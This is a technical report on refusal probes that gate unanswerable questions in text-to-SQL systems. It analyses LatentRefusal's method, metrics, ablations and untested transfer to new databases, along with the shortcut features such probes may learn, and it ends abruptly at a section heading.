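# Gating new text-to-SQL deployments without labelled data: how far refusal probes transfer across databases

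## Unanswerable database questions and the gate that refuses them

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. For example, a nurse who knows no SQL types "How many patients came in last March?" A language model writes the query, the database runs it, and the nurse gets a number. The model works from the question and the schema, a description of the database's tables, columns and links that the developer puts in the prompt.

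Users sometimes ask questions that the database cannot answer, though most text-to-SQL research has assumed that it can answer them all. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner et al., 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic, partly because users did not know the schema and partly because ordinary language is imprecise.

Language models tend to write a query even when the database cannot answer the question. A query that fails does little harm because the user sees an error message, but one that runs and answers a different question returns a plausible table with no sign of the mistake. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues for refusing early on these grounds, since wrong SQL can silently corrupt a report, whereas a wrong sentence in a chat is only text. It proposes a refusal probe, a small classifier that reads the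 language model's internal activity and blocks unanswerable questions before the model writes any SQL. Ren, Hu and colleagues train a new probe for each deployment, and whether one probe could work on databases absent from its training data remains open.

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on querying hospital records. Systems earned one point for a correct query or a correct refusal, zero for refusing an answerable question, and minus ten for a wrong query or for any query on an unanswerable question. A fifth of the questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused everything scored 20%. One of the eight teams scored 14% with the penalty set to zero and −713% with it set to ten. The organisers chose the penalty of ten without measuring it, but with any penalty of about that size, a hospital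 would do better with no system than with that team's.

### One question, two labels

A hospital database has two tables, `patients(id, name, birth_date)` and `visits(patient_id, admit_date, ward)`. A manager asks, "What is the average length of stay per ward?" The database records when patients arrived but not when they left, so no query can compute the length of a stay. A model might still write a query that subtracts `admit_date` from today's date, or one that measures the gap between a patient's successive admissions. Either query would run and return a figure for each ward.

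If `visits` also had a `discharge_date` column, the question would be easy to answer by subtracting one date from the other and averaging by ward. The correct label would change from unanswerable to answerable even though the question stayed the same. Answerability therefore depends on both the question and the schema, and a classifier that looked only at the question would get one of the two cases wrong.

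Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, used the same method in reverse to build a benchmark, TriageSQL. They took answerable questions and deleted one to three columns that the correct query needed. A classifier could then learn to label a question "unanswerable" just because its schema had gaps, so they also deleted columns that the query did not need and kept the label "answerable". Adding these control items to the data reduced the share of questions lacking needed information that their baseline classifier identified from 64% to 41%.

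Answerability can be defined more exactly by counting the queries a question maps to. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) call a question ambiguous if, given the database, it maps to at least two non-equivalent SQL queries, meaning queries that return different results. Ren and colleagues call a question answerable if it resolves to a unique valid query. Taken together, a count of one means the question is answerable, zero means something is missing, and two or more means it is ambiguous. *ABISS* (2026) also takes into account a knowledge base that accompanies the database. For example, "List recent courses" is ambiguous until a document defines "recent".

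Ren and colleagues use "unanswerable" for both the zero case and the many case, and this report does the same from here on. However, an ambiguous question usually calls for a clarifying question, while a missing column calls for a plain refusal, and a gate with only two outputs cannot show the user which applies.

### Grounds of unanswerability

The reason a question cannot be answered is its ground of unanswerability, a term from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes in general question answering. Text-to-SQL benchmarks cover many grounds and were built in different ways. TriageSQL pools about 390,000 question–schema pairs from about twenty older datasets. For *PRACTIQ*, Dong, Kumar and colleagues (2024) assembled about 2,800 conversations, mostly by altering the database and leaving the question unchanged. For AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata generated 846 databases in 16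 domains, each designed to support a chosen ambiguity, and paid people to write the questions. For OncoMX-NAQ, Saxer and colleagues had GPT-4o draft questions from the schema of a cancer-biomarker database, then picked 80 by hand.

| Ground | Example | What goes wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column | "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?" | The schema has no nation column | Zhang and colleagues |
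| Missing value | "What is the ground name of New York Yankees?" | No row names that team | Dong and colleagues |
| Unsupported join | Which student borrowed a given library book? | No key links students to the library tables | Dong and colleagues |
| Ambiguous column | "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" | Standing and seating capacity are separate columns | Dong and colleagues |
| Ambiguous value | "Who is the Chemistry teacher?" | The table lists organic and physical chemistry | Dong and colleagues |
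| Undefined criterion | "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" | The question fixes no comparison | Saxer and colleagues |
| Missing context | "What are the genes that cause it?" | "It" has no referent | Saxer and colleagues |
| Ambiguous scope | "What activities does each gym offer?" | Activities common to all gyms, or a list for each | Saparina and Lapata |
| Ambiguous attachment | Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract | The contract may restrict both groups or only the editors | Saparina and Lapata |
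| Vagueness | A question about a "banking institution" | It may mean the bank, the branch or both | Saparina and Lapata |
| Outside knowledge | "Which biomarkers are mentioned in the 2023 Nobel Prize research?" | The database does not cover the prize | Saxer and colleagues |
| Beyond SQL | Why does a certain gene cause cancer only in some patients? | The user wants an explanation | Saxer and colleagues |
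| Not a database question | "But they say they don't have any human side effects, hum!" | Small talk | Zhang and colleagues |

The information a gate needs depends on why a question is unanswerable. Small talk is unanswerable under any schema, and a gate can recognise it from the wording alone. Detecting a missing column requires comparing the question with the schema. Even that comparison can't reveal a missing value, because the schema lists columns but not the rows inside them. Saxer and colleagues saw the effect of this in a prompted model, which was close to perfect on missing columns but never got more than half of the missing-value questions right. It reached only 30% on ambiguous columns, usually failing because it picked one column that fitted and carried on.

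Questions from real users are scarcer. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled 222 hospital staff and kept the questions that the records could not answer, such as when a patient's next visit would be. The organisers of the 2024 competition, which reused this material, report that most of these real questions were easy to filter out using word sequences and the model's own output scores, so they added adversarially written ones.

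### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these hidden states while keeping the language model frozen. A refusal probe gives each question a score between 0 and 1, which we interpret here as how unanswerable the question is. Adding a threshold turns the probe into a gate that refuses every question scoring above the threshold and sends the rest on to SQL generation.

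Suppose ten questions reach the hospital gate. Four are unanswerable and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Six are answerable and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the gate refuses four questions, three of them correctly. The answerable question at 0.7 is a false refusal, and the unanswerable one at 0.3 is a missed refusal. Precision, the share of refusals that were correct, is 3/4. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the gate refused, is also 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R), or 0.75 here. An F1 score needs context because a gate that refuses everything already scores 0.67 on a test set that is half unanswerable.

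AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ten questions form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the unanswerable question scores higher in 21 of them, giving an AUROC of 0.875. If every score were half as large on another database, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but no score would reach the gate's threshold of 0.5, so it would refuse nothing and F1 would drop to zero. A good AUROC on a new database therefore shows that a workable threshold exists there, but not what it is.

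C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. A classifier with a "reject option" declines to answer when it is too uncertain, and the right cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and assume that the model writes correct SQL whenever correct SQL exists. Under the hospital competition's scoring, answering earns (1 − *u*) − 10*u* on average and refusing earns *u*, so refusing is better once *u* exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. With no penalty for errors, the cut-off would be 1/2. Using either cut-off requires a trustworthy estimate of *u* on the database in question.

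### Three ways to refuse

The simplest method is to tell the model to abstain when it should. This needs only one ordinary generation, with no labels or access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models behind an API. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16 recent models with 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions they were made from. Stronger warnings helped the models catch more flaws but also made them write SQL for fewer sound questions. Without any warning, the models recognised 32% of the flaws. A note that the question might contain errors raised this to 67%, while the share of sound questions that got SQL fell from 99% to 90%. When the prompt asserted that the question was flawed, detection rose to 93% and SQL for sound questions fell to 52%.

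The averages slightly understate how well the best models do. Under the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught 71% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the sound questions. Unprompted detection is also improving, from 26% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for GPT-6.1-Sol, although the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still caught just under half of the flaws. Detection varied widely by type of flaw. With the mild warning, the models spotted 97% of self-contradictory questions but only 24% of ambiguous ones and 19% of those with unclear intent.

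Worked examples in the prompt improve detection, but they are labelled data. Saxer and colleagues got 37% detection from written rules alone and close to 80% after adding both answerable and unanswerable examples. They drew the unanswerable examples from the same 80-question set they were testing on, leaving out only the question being tested. A team connecting a new database has no labelled set like this to draw from.

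A second approach samples several answers and measures how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups the samples by meaning and refuses when they fall into many groups. The score needs no labels, but it requires repeated runs. Ren and colleagues give the time for ten samples as 740 milliseconds in one place and as ten runs of 52 milliseconds in another, while their probe takes 54 milliseconds in total. Grouping is also harder for SQL, because two queries can look different and mean the same. The surest way to compare them is to run both, which a safety gate is meant to prevent. Ren and colleagues compared the text of the queries instead, and they acknowledge that this may understate the method's performance. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. If all ten samples subtract `admit_date` from today's date, they agree perfectly and the hospital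 gate accepts a wrong answer.

The remaining approach reads the model's hidden states. Ren and colleagues' probe adds about 2 milliseconds to a single pass through the model and decides before any SQL is written. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) also uses hidden layers, at the step where the model matches the question to tables and columns. Deciding this early has a drawback. In *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks in locally run models, hidden states taken after the model had answered predicted correctness better than those taken before, because they also reflect the answer. This kind of probe also requires a model whose internals the developer can open and, above all, labels. Ren and colleagues used around 300 labelled questions per dataset.

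Every label-free score still needs a threshold. One team in the hospital competition refused questions when the model's token probabilities were too low. This method needs no trained detector, but the team set the cut-off from the proportion of unanswerable questions in the validation set, and that proportion is unknown for a new database.

### What a new deployment has to work with

Data-free deployment means using a gate on a target database without any labelled questions from that database for training, tuning or setting the threshold. A gate is execution-free if it runs no SQL while deciding, which is a separate property. Ren and colleagues' gate is execution-free but not data-free. Their goal for future work is a single probe that could gate any text-to-SQL deployment without re-tuning. They propose pursuing it through domain-invariant representation learning, which looks for features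 that behave alike on every database, and meta-learning, which trains across many databases so that a new one needs little or no adaptation.

How hard it is to gate a new database depends on what data is available for it. The easiest case is when someone has already labelled questions for that database. Ren and colleagues report that training on roughly 300 labelled questions takes about ten minutes on one A100 graphics card, so the main requirement is a person who knows the schema well enough to label them.

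Often a deployment has unlabelled target questions instead, such as a log of what staff typed during a trial month. A log shows how users phrase questions and which columns they care about. It can also support pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels the questions and then trains on those labels. The winning team in the hospital competition used pseudo-labelled unanswerable questions, though the organisers warn that fine-tuning on pseudo-labels at test time suits a fixed benchmark and may not carry over to live use. A hospital's gate has to decide on each question as it arrives, including the first, without the full set of questions that a benchmark provides.

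On the first day of a deployment, a developer may have only the schema. They can still have a model generate answerable and unanswerable questions for it, and treat the intended labels as the true ones. Lin and colleagues' construction log gives some evidence of how reliable such labels are. A model asked to write flawed questions produced 15,192. A second model passed 6,408 of them, and human reviewers approved 2,248 of those. Lin and colleagues also started from sound questions with correct SQL, which a developer with only a schema would not have.

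## How a refusal probe reads the model's hidden states

A language model's hidden states can carry evidence that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes this pattern for impossible maths and code questions, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden-state direction that marked a question as impossible was nearly at right angles to the directions linked to safety refusals, which would explain why the models answered anyway. If database questions work the same way, a classifier attached to the hidden states could catch unanswerable questions that the model's output does not flag. LatentRefusal rests on this idea, and Ren and colleagues tried it on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B.

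### From a question to a matrix

A manager might ask for the average length of stay per ward when the database records admissions but not discharges. The first step is to put the schema and the question into a prompt. Ren and colleagues' published template starts with a statement that the model writes SQL and does not analyse data. It then lists the schema, the question, five signs of an answerable question (such as asking for an average of past data) and nine signs of an unanswerable one (such as asking for a forecast or an opinion). It ends with an instruction to give a verdict in a fixed format.

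The model processes this prompt once without generating any text. At each layer, each of the prompt's *T* tokens has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Together, these hidden states form a *T* × 4,096 matrix *H*, which contains about four million numbers for a 1,000-token prompt. The probe uses the matrix from a single layer, which Ren and colleagues choose using development data (labelled questions held back from training).

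Both models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because `admit_date` comes before the question in the prompt, its hidden state is the same whether the manager asks about lengths of stay or the number of admissions. Only tokens from the question onwards can reflect a mismatch between the question and the schema. If a prompt has 800 tokens before the question, 20 in the question and 180 after it, four-fifths of the matrix is identical for every question about that database.

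The template may also make the gate slower than reported. Ren and colleagues' figure of 2 milliseconds of overhead assumes that the model has to process the prompt anyway. But the template is for judging whether a question is answerable, not for generating SQL, and their pseudocode for an optional extension uses one prompt for the refusal decision and another for the answer. If the gate works this way in practice, an answerable question needs a second pass with the SQL prompt, and the true overhead is closer to the full 54 milliseconds. A screenshot from their production system, which runs on a cheaper RTX 4090 graphics card, shows about 467 milliseconds per decision.

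### The TRGE encoder

Ren and colleagues call their probe a Tri-Residual Gated Encoder, or TRGE. It first replaces any invalid numbers in *H*, shrinks each token's hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 512, and adds a learned vector that marks the token's position in the prompt. The result, *Z*, then passes through four layers of the same design. Each layer computes:

```
U  = Z + Attn(LN(Z))
V  = U + MLP(LN(U))
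Z' = V + SwiGLU(LN(V))
```

LN, or layer normalisation, rescales each token's numbers to a common range. Attn is self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mix of information from the other tokens. MLP is a small neural network that works on each token separately. Every line adds its result to what was there before, which is what "residual" means. The first two lines are a standard Transformer layer, the building block of most language models. Ren and colleagues added the third:

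```
SwiGLU(x) = W_d ( SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x) )
```

The three *W* matrices are learned, ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and SiLU(*a*) = *a*·σ(*a*), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SiLU(*W_g x*) acts as a gate on *W_u x*. When an entry of *W_g x* is 5, the gate multiplies the matching entry of *W_u x* by about 4.97. When it is −5, the gate multiplies that entry by about −0.03, which shrinks it to nearly zero.

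The gate is meant to handle long schemas. Most columns are irrelevant to any given question, so the gate should pass little for them and a lot for the few tokens that show a mismatch, such as "stay" in the manager's question. The equations achieve less than this, because a closed gate adds nothing for a token but *V* still goes on to the next layer unchanged, with all its schema content. To remove that content, the branch would have to learn to produce its opposite. The gate also works on one token at a time, so the attention step has to make any comparison between "length of stay" and the column names. The component is not specific to refusal, since Qwen (2025) lists SwiGLU among the standard parts of the Qwen3 models.

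TRGE's attention and position vectors also matter for a new database. In the published pseudocode, the attention has no left-to-right restriction, so the probe can compare a column name with a question that comes after it. It could therefore detect a mismatch that the language model missed. The position vectors are a possible weakness because a prompt longer than any in the training data would use vectors that training never adjusted. For this reason alone, a gate trained on small schemas might go wrong on a large one. Ren and colleagues do not test this, and they cap prompts at 2,048 tokens in their main experiments.

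After the fourth layer, the probe averages the token vectors into a single vector *r* (mean pooling). It then computes a score *s* = *w*·*r* + *b*, with learned weights *w* and *b*, and converts the score into the probability that the question is answerable, *p̂* = σ(*s*). The probability that the question is unanswerable is 1 − *p̂*.

### Training and the threshold

In training, each labelled question has *y* = 1 if it is answerable and *y* = 0 if it is not, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

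```
loss = −[ y · ln(p̂) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p̂) ]
```

The manager's question has *y* = 0, so the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.30, if the probe gives it *p̂* = 0.9, and 0.11 if *p̂* = 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to *s* is *p̂* − *y*, so confident mistakes change the weights most. Ren and colleagues got their best result on TriageSQL, an F1 of 87.1, with a variant called label smoothing, which replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values to discourage overconfidence. The plain loss gave an F1 of 84.8.

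Finally, the gate compares *p̂*, which measures answerability, with a threshold τ and refuses when *p̂* is lower. Ren and colleagues set τ on the development set, for instance to catch most unanswerable questions while keeping false refusals under a chosen limit.

Ren and colleagues use labels to train the probe, choose the layer, pick the training epoch with the best F1, and set the threshold. A team with no labelled questions for its own database has to take the trained probe and these settings from somewhere else.

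Three hundred labelled questions per deployment may be an underestimate. Ren and colleagues split their data 8:2 between training and validation, so if the 300 are only the training part, a new deployment needs about 75 more. The probe has 19 million parameters, or more than 60,000 for each labelled question, so it can easily fit the peculiarities of one dataset. In their tests, F1 rose from 82.0 with one TRGE layer to 87.1 with four, then fell to 83.0 with twelve, a decline they attribute to overfitting.

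### Results on four datasets

Two of the four datasets, TriageSQL and AMBROSIA, are public text-to-SQL benchmarks. MD-Enterprise is a private Chinese dataset with expert labels that covers six business domains (stock, HR, loans, retail, risk control and supervision). SQuAD 2.0 is a reading-comprehension benchmark that involves no databases, and some of its questions cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. Ren and colleagues describe their version of TriageSQL as focused on medical intent, but the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built covers many subjects and has no medical category, so it is unclear which questions went into the test.

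The most informative baselines are SAPLMA, TSV and DeepSeek-Chat. SAPLMA is a supervised probe like LatentRefusal, but it feeds only the last token's hidden state to a small neural network. TSV learns a direction in the hidden states that separates the two classes, shifts the hidden states along it, and compares the result with a typical example of each class. DeepSeek-Chat is a commercial model prompted with written instructions and no examples. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

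| Method | MD-Enterprise | AMBROSIA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriageSQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal, Llama | 99.6 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| LatentRefusal, Qwen | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| SAPLMA, Llama | 97.5 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 82.9 |
| SAPLMA, Qwen | 97.8 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| TSV, Llama | 97.4 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| TSV, Qwen | 98.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
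| DeepSeek-Chat, prompted | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 77.8 | 83.2 |

LatentRefusal has the best average on both models, but much of its lead over SAPLMA comes from SQuAD 2.0. On the three text-to-SQL datasets alone, LatentRefusal averages 88.9 with Qwen and SAPLMA averages 87.2, a gap of 1.7 points instead of 4.2. With Llama the gap is 3.8 points. SAPLMA, a much simpler probe on a single token, comes fairly close on text-to-SQL and is marginally ahead on AMBROSIA with Qwen.

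MD-Enterprise is the dataset in the table closest to a real deployment, but it doesn't distinguish the methods well. DeepSeek-Chat scored 97.2 on it without any training, so most of the dataset's unanswerable questions must be easy to spot. Because the data are private, nobody outside the team can check why.

The AMBROSIA scores are hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues do not report the mix of classes in the test set. Saparina and Lapata collected 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 clear ones. If the test set has those proportions and "answerable" is the positive class, a gate that accepts every question would get an F1 of 82, slightly above LatentRefusal's 80.9. If the classes were equal, the same gate would get 67, and LatentRefusal's score would be a substantial improvement.

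For a new database, DeepSeek-Chat is the most relevant baseline in the table because it had no labelled questions, while every probe had them from the dataset it was tested on. With Qwen, LatentRefusal beats it by an average of 5.7 points, almost all from AMBROSIA and TriageSQL. A probe that lost more than about six points on moving to a new database would therefore do worse than asking a model whether the question is answerable. Ren and colleagues do not say which version of DeepSeek-Chat they used, and this baseline has probably improved since, given that Lin and colleagues found newer models detected more flawed questions even without a warning.

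### What the ablations support

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system and measures the effect. Ren and colleagues ran all their ablations with Qwen-3-8B on TriageSQL. In one set, they varied the layer that supplies the hidden states and used a separate probe for each layer. They number the layers backwards from the last and describe −32 as the first layer of a 32-layer model. But Qwen-3-8B has 36 layers, according to the Qwen team, so −32 is the fifth layer and their preferred −16 is the twenty-first. The table uses the corrected layer numbers and gives all scores in per cent.

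| Layer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (last) | 84.4 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| 29 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 97.8 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| 21 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 99.8 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 13 | 84.4 | 76.4 | 99.8 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 5 | 82.9 | 74.7 | 99.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that refusal signals peak in the middle layers and that later layers may turn them into confident mistakes. The differences between layers are too small to establish this. F1 varies by only 1.7 points, and AUROC is the same at layer 5 as at layer 21. With the reported 300 test questions, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2 points.

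The test set may have been larger. Recall of 99.8% is impossible with 300 questions, because a single miss gives 99.7%. A set of 400 positive and 394 negative questions would reproduce every accuracy, precision and recall figure in the table. The standard error would then be about 1.3 points, which is still too large to clearly separate the layers. If all five probes were tested on the same questions, a paired comparison could be more sensitive, but it would need per-question results, which Ren and colleagues do not publish.

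Training also adds noise to the scores, and every figure comes from a single run with one random seed. Varying the dropout rate, a routine training setting, moves F1 between 85.4 and 87.1, the same range as varying the layer. The best score, 87.1, appears in both the ablations and the main results. If the two share a test set, Ren and colleagues chose the best configuration on the same questions they used to report the TriageSQL score, which is therefore slightly too high.

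A probe attached at layer 5, near the start of the model, ranks questions as well as one attached past the middle. This may be because the probe is largely classifying the text itself, though that is an inference and not a finding of Ren and colleagues. The probe's four attention layers, working on something close to the words of the prompt, amount to a small text classifier and might need little of the language model's processing.

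A probe trained on TriageSQL could rely on the wording of the questions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to sort the dataset's questions into five types, and it reached an F1 of 92% on a type made up mostly of statements about tables rather than questions. Such wording cues may not carry over to another database. But five layers are enough for a language model to start combining information across tokens, so a genuine signal that forms early would give the same result. Training TRGE on the token vectors that enter the first layer would help distinguish these explanations, but Ren and colleagues report no such control.

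Their other set of ablations changes the probe.

| Probe design | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full TRGE | 87.1 |
| Without the SwiGLU branch | 85.4 |
| GeGLU gate in its place | 85.1 |
| Plain MLP in its place | 83.0 |
| GLU gate in its place | 75.5 |
| Linear probe | 70.4 |

Removing the gate lowers the score by only 1.7 points, although Ren and colleagues call it essential. Oddly, a GLU gate scored about ten points lower than no gate, even though it differs from SwiGLU only in using a plain sigmoid instead of SiLU. A network can learn to ignore a branch that doesn't help, so a bad training run seems more likely to be the cause than a bad design. If so, other gaps in the table could also be due to chance in a single run.

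It is also unclear which design produced these numbers. The reported model sizes grow by about 3.1 million parameters with each additional TRGE layer, but the widths Ren and colleagues list for the attention, MLP and SwiGLU parts imply about 8.4 million per layer.

The linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs. It scored 70.4, barely above the 67 that a probe would get by calling every question positive. Ren and colleagues take this as confirmation that detecting unanswerable questions requires complex, non-linear interactions between the question and the schema. Averaging the token states may also be part of the reason. If the linear probe averages over the whole prompt, as TRGE does at the end, a cue in two tokens out of a thousand contributes only 0.2% of the average, and most of the rest is schema that the model processed before reaching the question. Unlike a linear probe, TRGE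 can move information between tokens before it averages. SAPLMA avoids averaging by using the last token and scored 82.6 on the same data, but it is also non-linear, so a linear probe on the last token would have been a better test of whether averaging matters.

### The error rates behind the best score

At layer 21, the probe has an F1 of 87.1, but nearly all of its errors are false positives. Its precision is 77.2%, its recall is 99.8% and its accuracy is 85.0%. For every 100 positive questions, it misses 0.2 and wrongly labels about 29.5 negative questions as positive. Those 29.7 errors are 15% of all questions, so the total is about 198, of which 98 are negative. The probe therefore mislabels about 30% of negative questions.

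What this means for a user depends on which class is positive, which Ren and colleagues do not state. They describe recall as the share of unanswerable questions caught, which would make unanswerable the positive class, but their training labels code answerable as 1, which standard software treats as positive. The last row of the table uses the hospital competition's scoring, with a penalty of ten for each bad answer, and assumes that every answerable question that gets through receives correct SQL.

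| | If "positive" means unanswerable | If "positive" means answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions let through | 0.2% | 30% |
| Answerable questions refused | 30% | 0.2% |
| Score under the hospital rules | 84% | −64% |

A gate that refused everything would score about 50% on the same questions. LatentRefusal may be a cautious gate that annoys users but protects them well, or it may let through nearly a third of the questions it should stop, in which case a hospital would be better off with no system.

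The error analysis slightly supports the second reading. Ren and colleagues describe two main types of failure. In one, the schema has a column similar to the one the user needs, such as `revenue` when the question needs `gross_profit`. In the other, the question requires a long chain of joins between tables, and the signs of a mismatch are weak. The first is clearly a missed refusal, and the second seems to be one too. If the probe had missed only one unanswerable question in 500, there would be few such cases to describe. This is weak evidence, since the analysis may draw on other datasets.

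The AUROC also shows how poorly the probe ranks the 30% of negatives it mislabels. The 70% it labels correctly score on the other side of the threshold from almost every positive, so nearly all the pairs they form with positives are in the right order. For the overall AUROC to be 0.884, the mislabelled negatives must be in the right order in only about 62% of their pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The probe can therefore barely tell these negatives from positives, and a different threshold would not fix this because the scores overlap.

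### What Ren and colleagues did not test

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, writing that "the probe currently requires fine-tuning to adapt to specific deployment scenarios", and they present quick retraining as their alternative to transfer without labels. Each score in the main results comes from a probe trained and tested on the same dataset. They include SQuAD 2.0 to assess generalisation across tasks, but they train on it too, so it shows only that the same method works on reading comprehension. The similar averages for Llama and Qwen don't show that probes transfer between models, because they trained separate probes for each model and never tested one model's probe on the other.

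No experiment deliberately trains on one schema and tests on another. Some test questions probably did involve unfamiliar schemas, because TriageSQL has about 34,000 databases and AMBROSIA has 846, while the probe trains on around 300 questions. TriageSQL's official split also uses different schemas for training and testing, but Ren and colleagues do not say whether they used it. Even where the schema was unfamiliar, the kinds of question were familiar, because the training and test questions come from the same sources and construction methods. In a real deployment, the users, the wording and the mix of unanswerable questions change along with the schema.

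The six domains of MD-Enterprise offered a better test, but Ren and colleagues merged them and trained a single probe on all six, so every domain in the test set had also been in training. The appendix has an algorithm for "multi-domain refusal training", but it trains a separate probe for each domain, and the main results don't use it. With the same data, they could have run a leave-one-domain-out test, training on five domains and testing on the sixth. At ten minutes per probe, all six runs would have taken about an hour.

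## What a probe learns besides unanswerability

Any feature that predicts the labels can lower a probe's training loss. The probe can predict them by comparing the question with the schema, but if the unanswerable training questions also share a topic or writing style, it can rely on that instead. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Ordinary test scores don't reveal shortcuts, since the test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions. On a new database, the same feature may be unrelated to the label or may predict the opposite one.

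### A shortcut in the hospital example

Hospital A's database records admissions and wards but not discharges. Suppose every unanswerable question in the probe's training data for this database is about length of stay, and no answerable question is. A probe that refuses whenever a question mentions length of stay will classify every training question correctly without using the schema. Hospital B's database records discharges but not wards. There, the same probe will refuse "What is the average length of stay?", which the database can answer, and accept "How many visits did each ward have?", which it can't.

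In practice, a probe probably learns a mixture of the real signal and the shortcut. Its score for how unanswerable a question is might then be:

```
s = a·m + b·d
```

In the mismatch term, *m* is 1 if the schema lacks something the question needs and 0 otherwise. In the domain term, *d* is 1 if the question mentions length of stay and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights *a* and *b*. In hospital A, *m* and *d* are equal for every question, so the scores depend only on *a* + *b*, and the labels don't determine how that total is split between *a* and *b*. The table assumes *a* = 1 and *b* = 3.

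| Database | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Length of stay: 1 + 3 = 4 | Visits per ward: 0 | 1 |
| Hospital B | Visits per ward: 1 | Length of stay: 3 | 0 |
| Library with no branch column | Loans per branch: 1 | Loans per month: 0 | 1 |

In hospital B the domain term has changed sign, and every answerable question scores higher than every unanswerable one. A probe can therefore rank questions backwards even when it contains a real mismatch signal. Let *r* be the share of unanswerable questions that have the shortcut feature minus the share of answerable questions that have it. The average gap between the two classes (unanswerable minus answerable) is then *a* + *b*·*r*. *r* is 1 in hospital A, 0 in the library and −1 in hospital B, where the gap is 1 − 3 = −2. With the weights swapped (*a* = 3, *b* = 1), the gap in hospital B would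 be +2 and the probe would still rank the questions correctly.

Training divides the weight partly according to how strongly each feature shows up in the hidden states. Training a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights finds the smallest *a*² + *b*² that separates the classes, so each feature's contribution grows with the square of its size. If mentioning length of stay shifts the hidden state three times as far as a mismatch does, the shortcut supplies nine-tenths of the score. TRGE isn't linear, so these proportions are only illustrative, but a topic is probably easier to read from hidden states than a missing column.

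Ren and colleagues recognise part of this risk. They warn that an ordinary Transformer probe may use its capacity to fit regularities in the schema, and they added the SwiGLU gate to suppress these. However, the gate learns from the same labels as the rest of the probe, so nothing in training would lead it to suppress a schema regularity that predicts the label.

### Shortcuts in text-to-SQL data

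| Possible shortcut | Why it might predict the label in training | How it could fail on a new database |
|---|---|---|
| Topic words | One database lacks the columns for a popular topic | The new database has those columns |
| Question style | The unanswerable items include chat and loose statements | Staff phrase all their questions alike |
| Schema length | Benchmark builders delete columns to make questions unanswerable | The new schema is long but still lacks a column |
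| Naming | Databases with cryptic column names supply most of the unanswerable items | Every column has a cryptic name |
| Writing method | A language model writes the unanswerable items and people write the rest | Users write both kinds |
| Language or prompt template | The training data combine sources with different class balances | Every question has the same language and template |

Some benchmark designs reduce these problems. Zhang and colleagues' control deletions in TriageSQL made schema length less informative. AMBROSIA pairs ambiguous questions with clear versions, which keeps the topic roughly constant. But a clear version must spell out one interpretation, so it is probably longer, and a probe could use question length as a shortcut.

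Language and template never vary within a single deployment, so they can't predict the label there, but they become shortcuts when a developer combines datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of malicious-prompt classifiers, uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can label every prompt in those eleven correctly by identifying which dataset it came from. A text-to-SQL team would create the same problem by taking its unanswerable questions from one benchmark and its answerable ones from another.

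### Evidence from harmful-prompt probes

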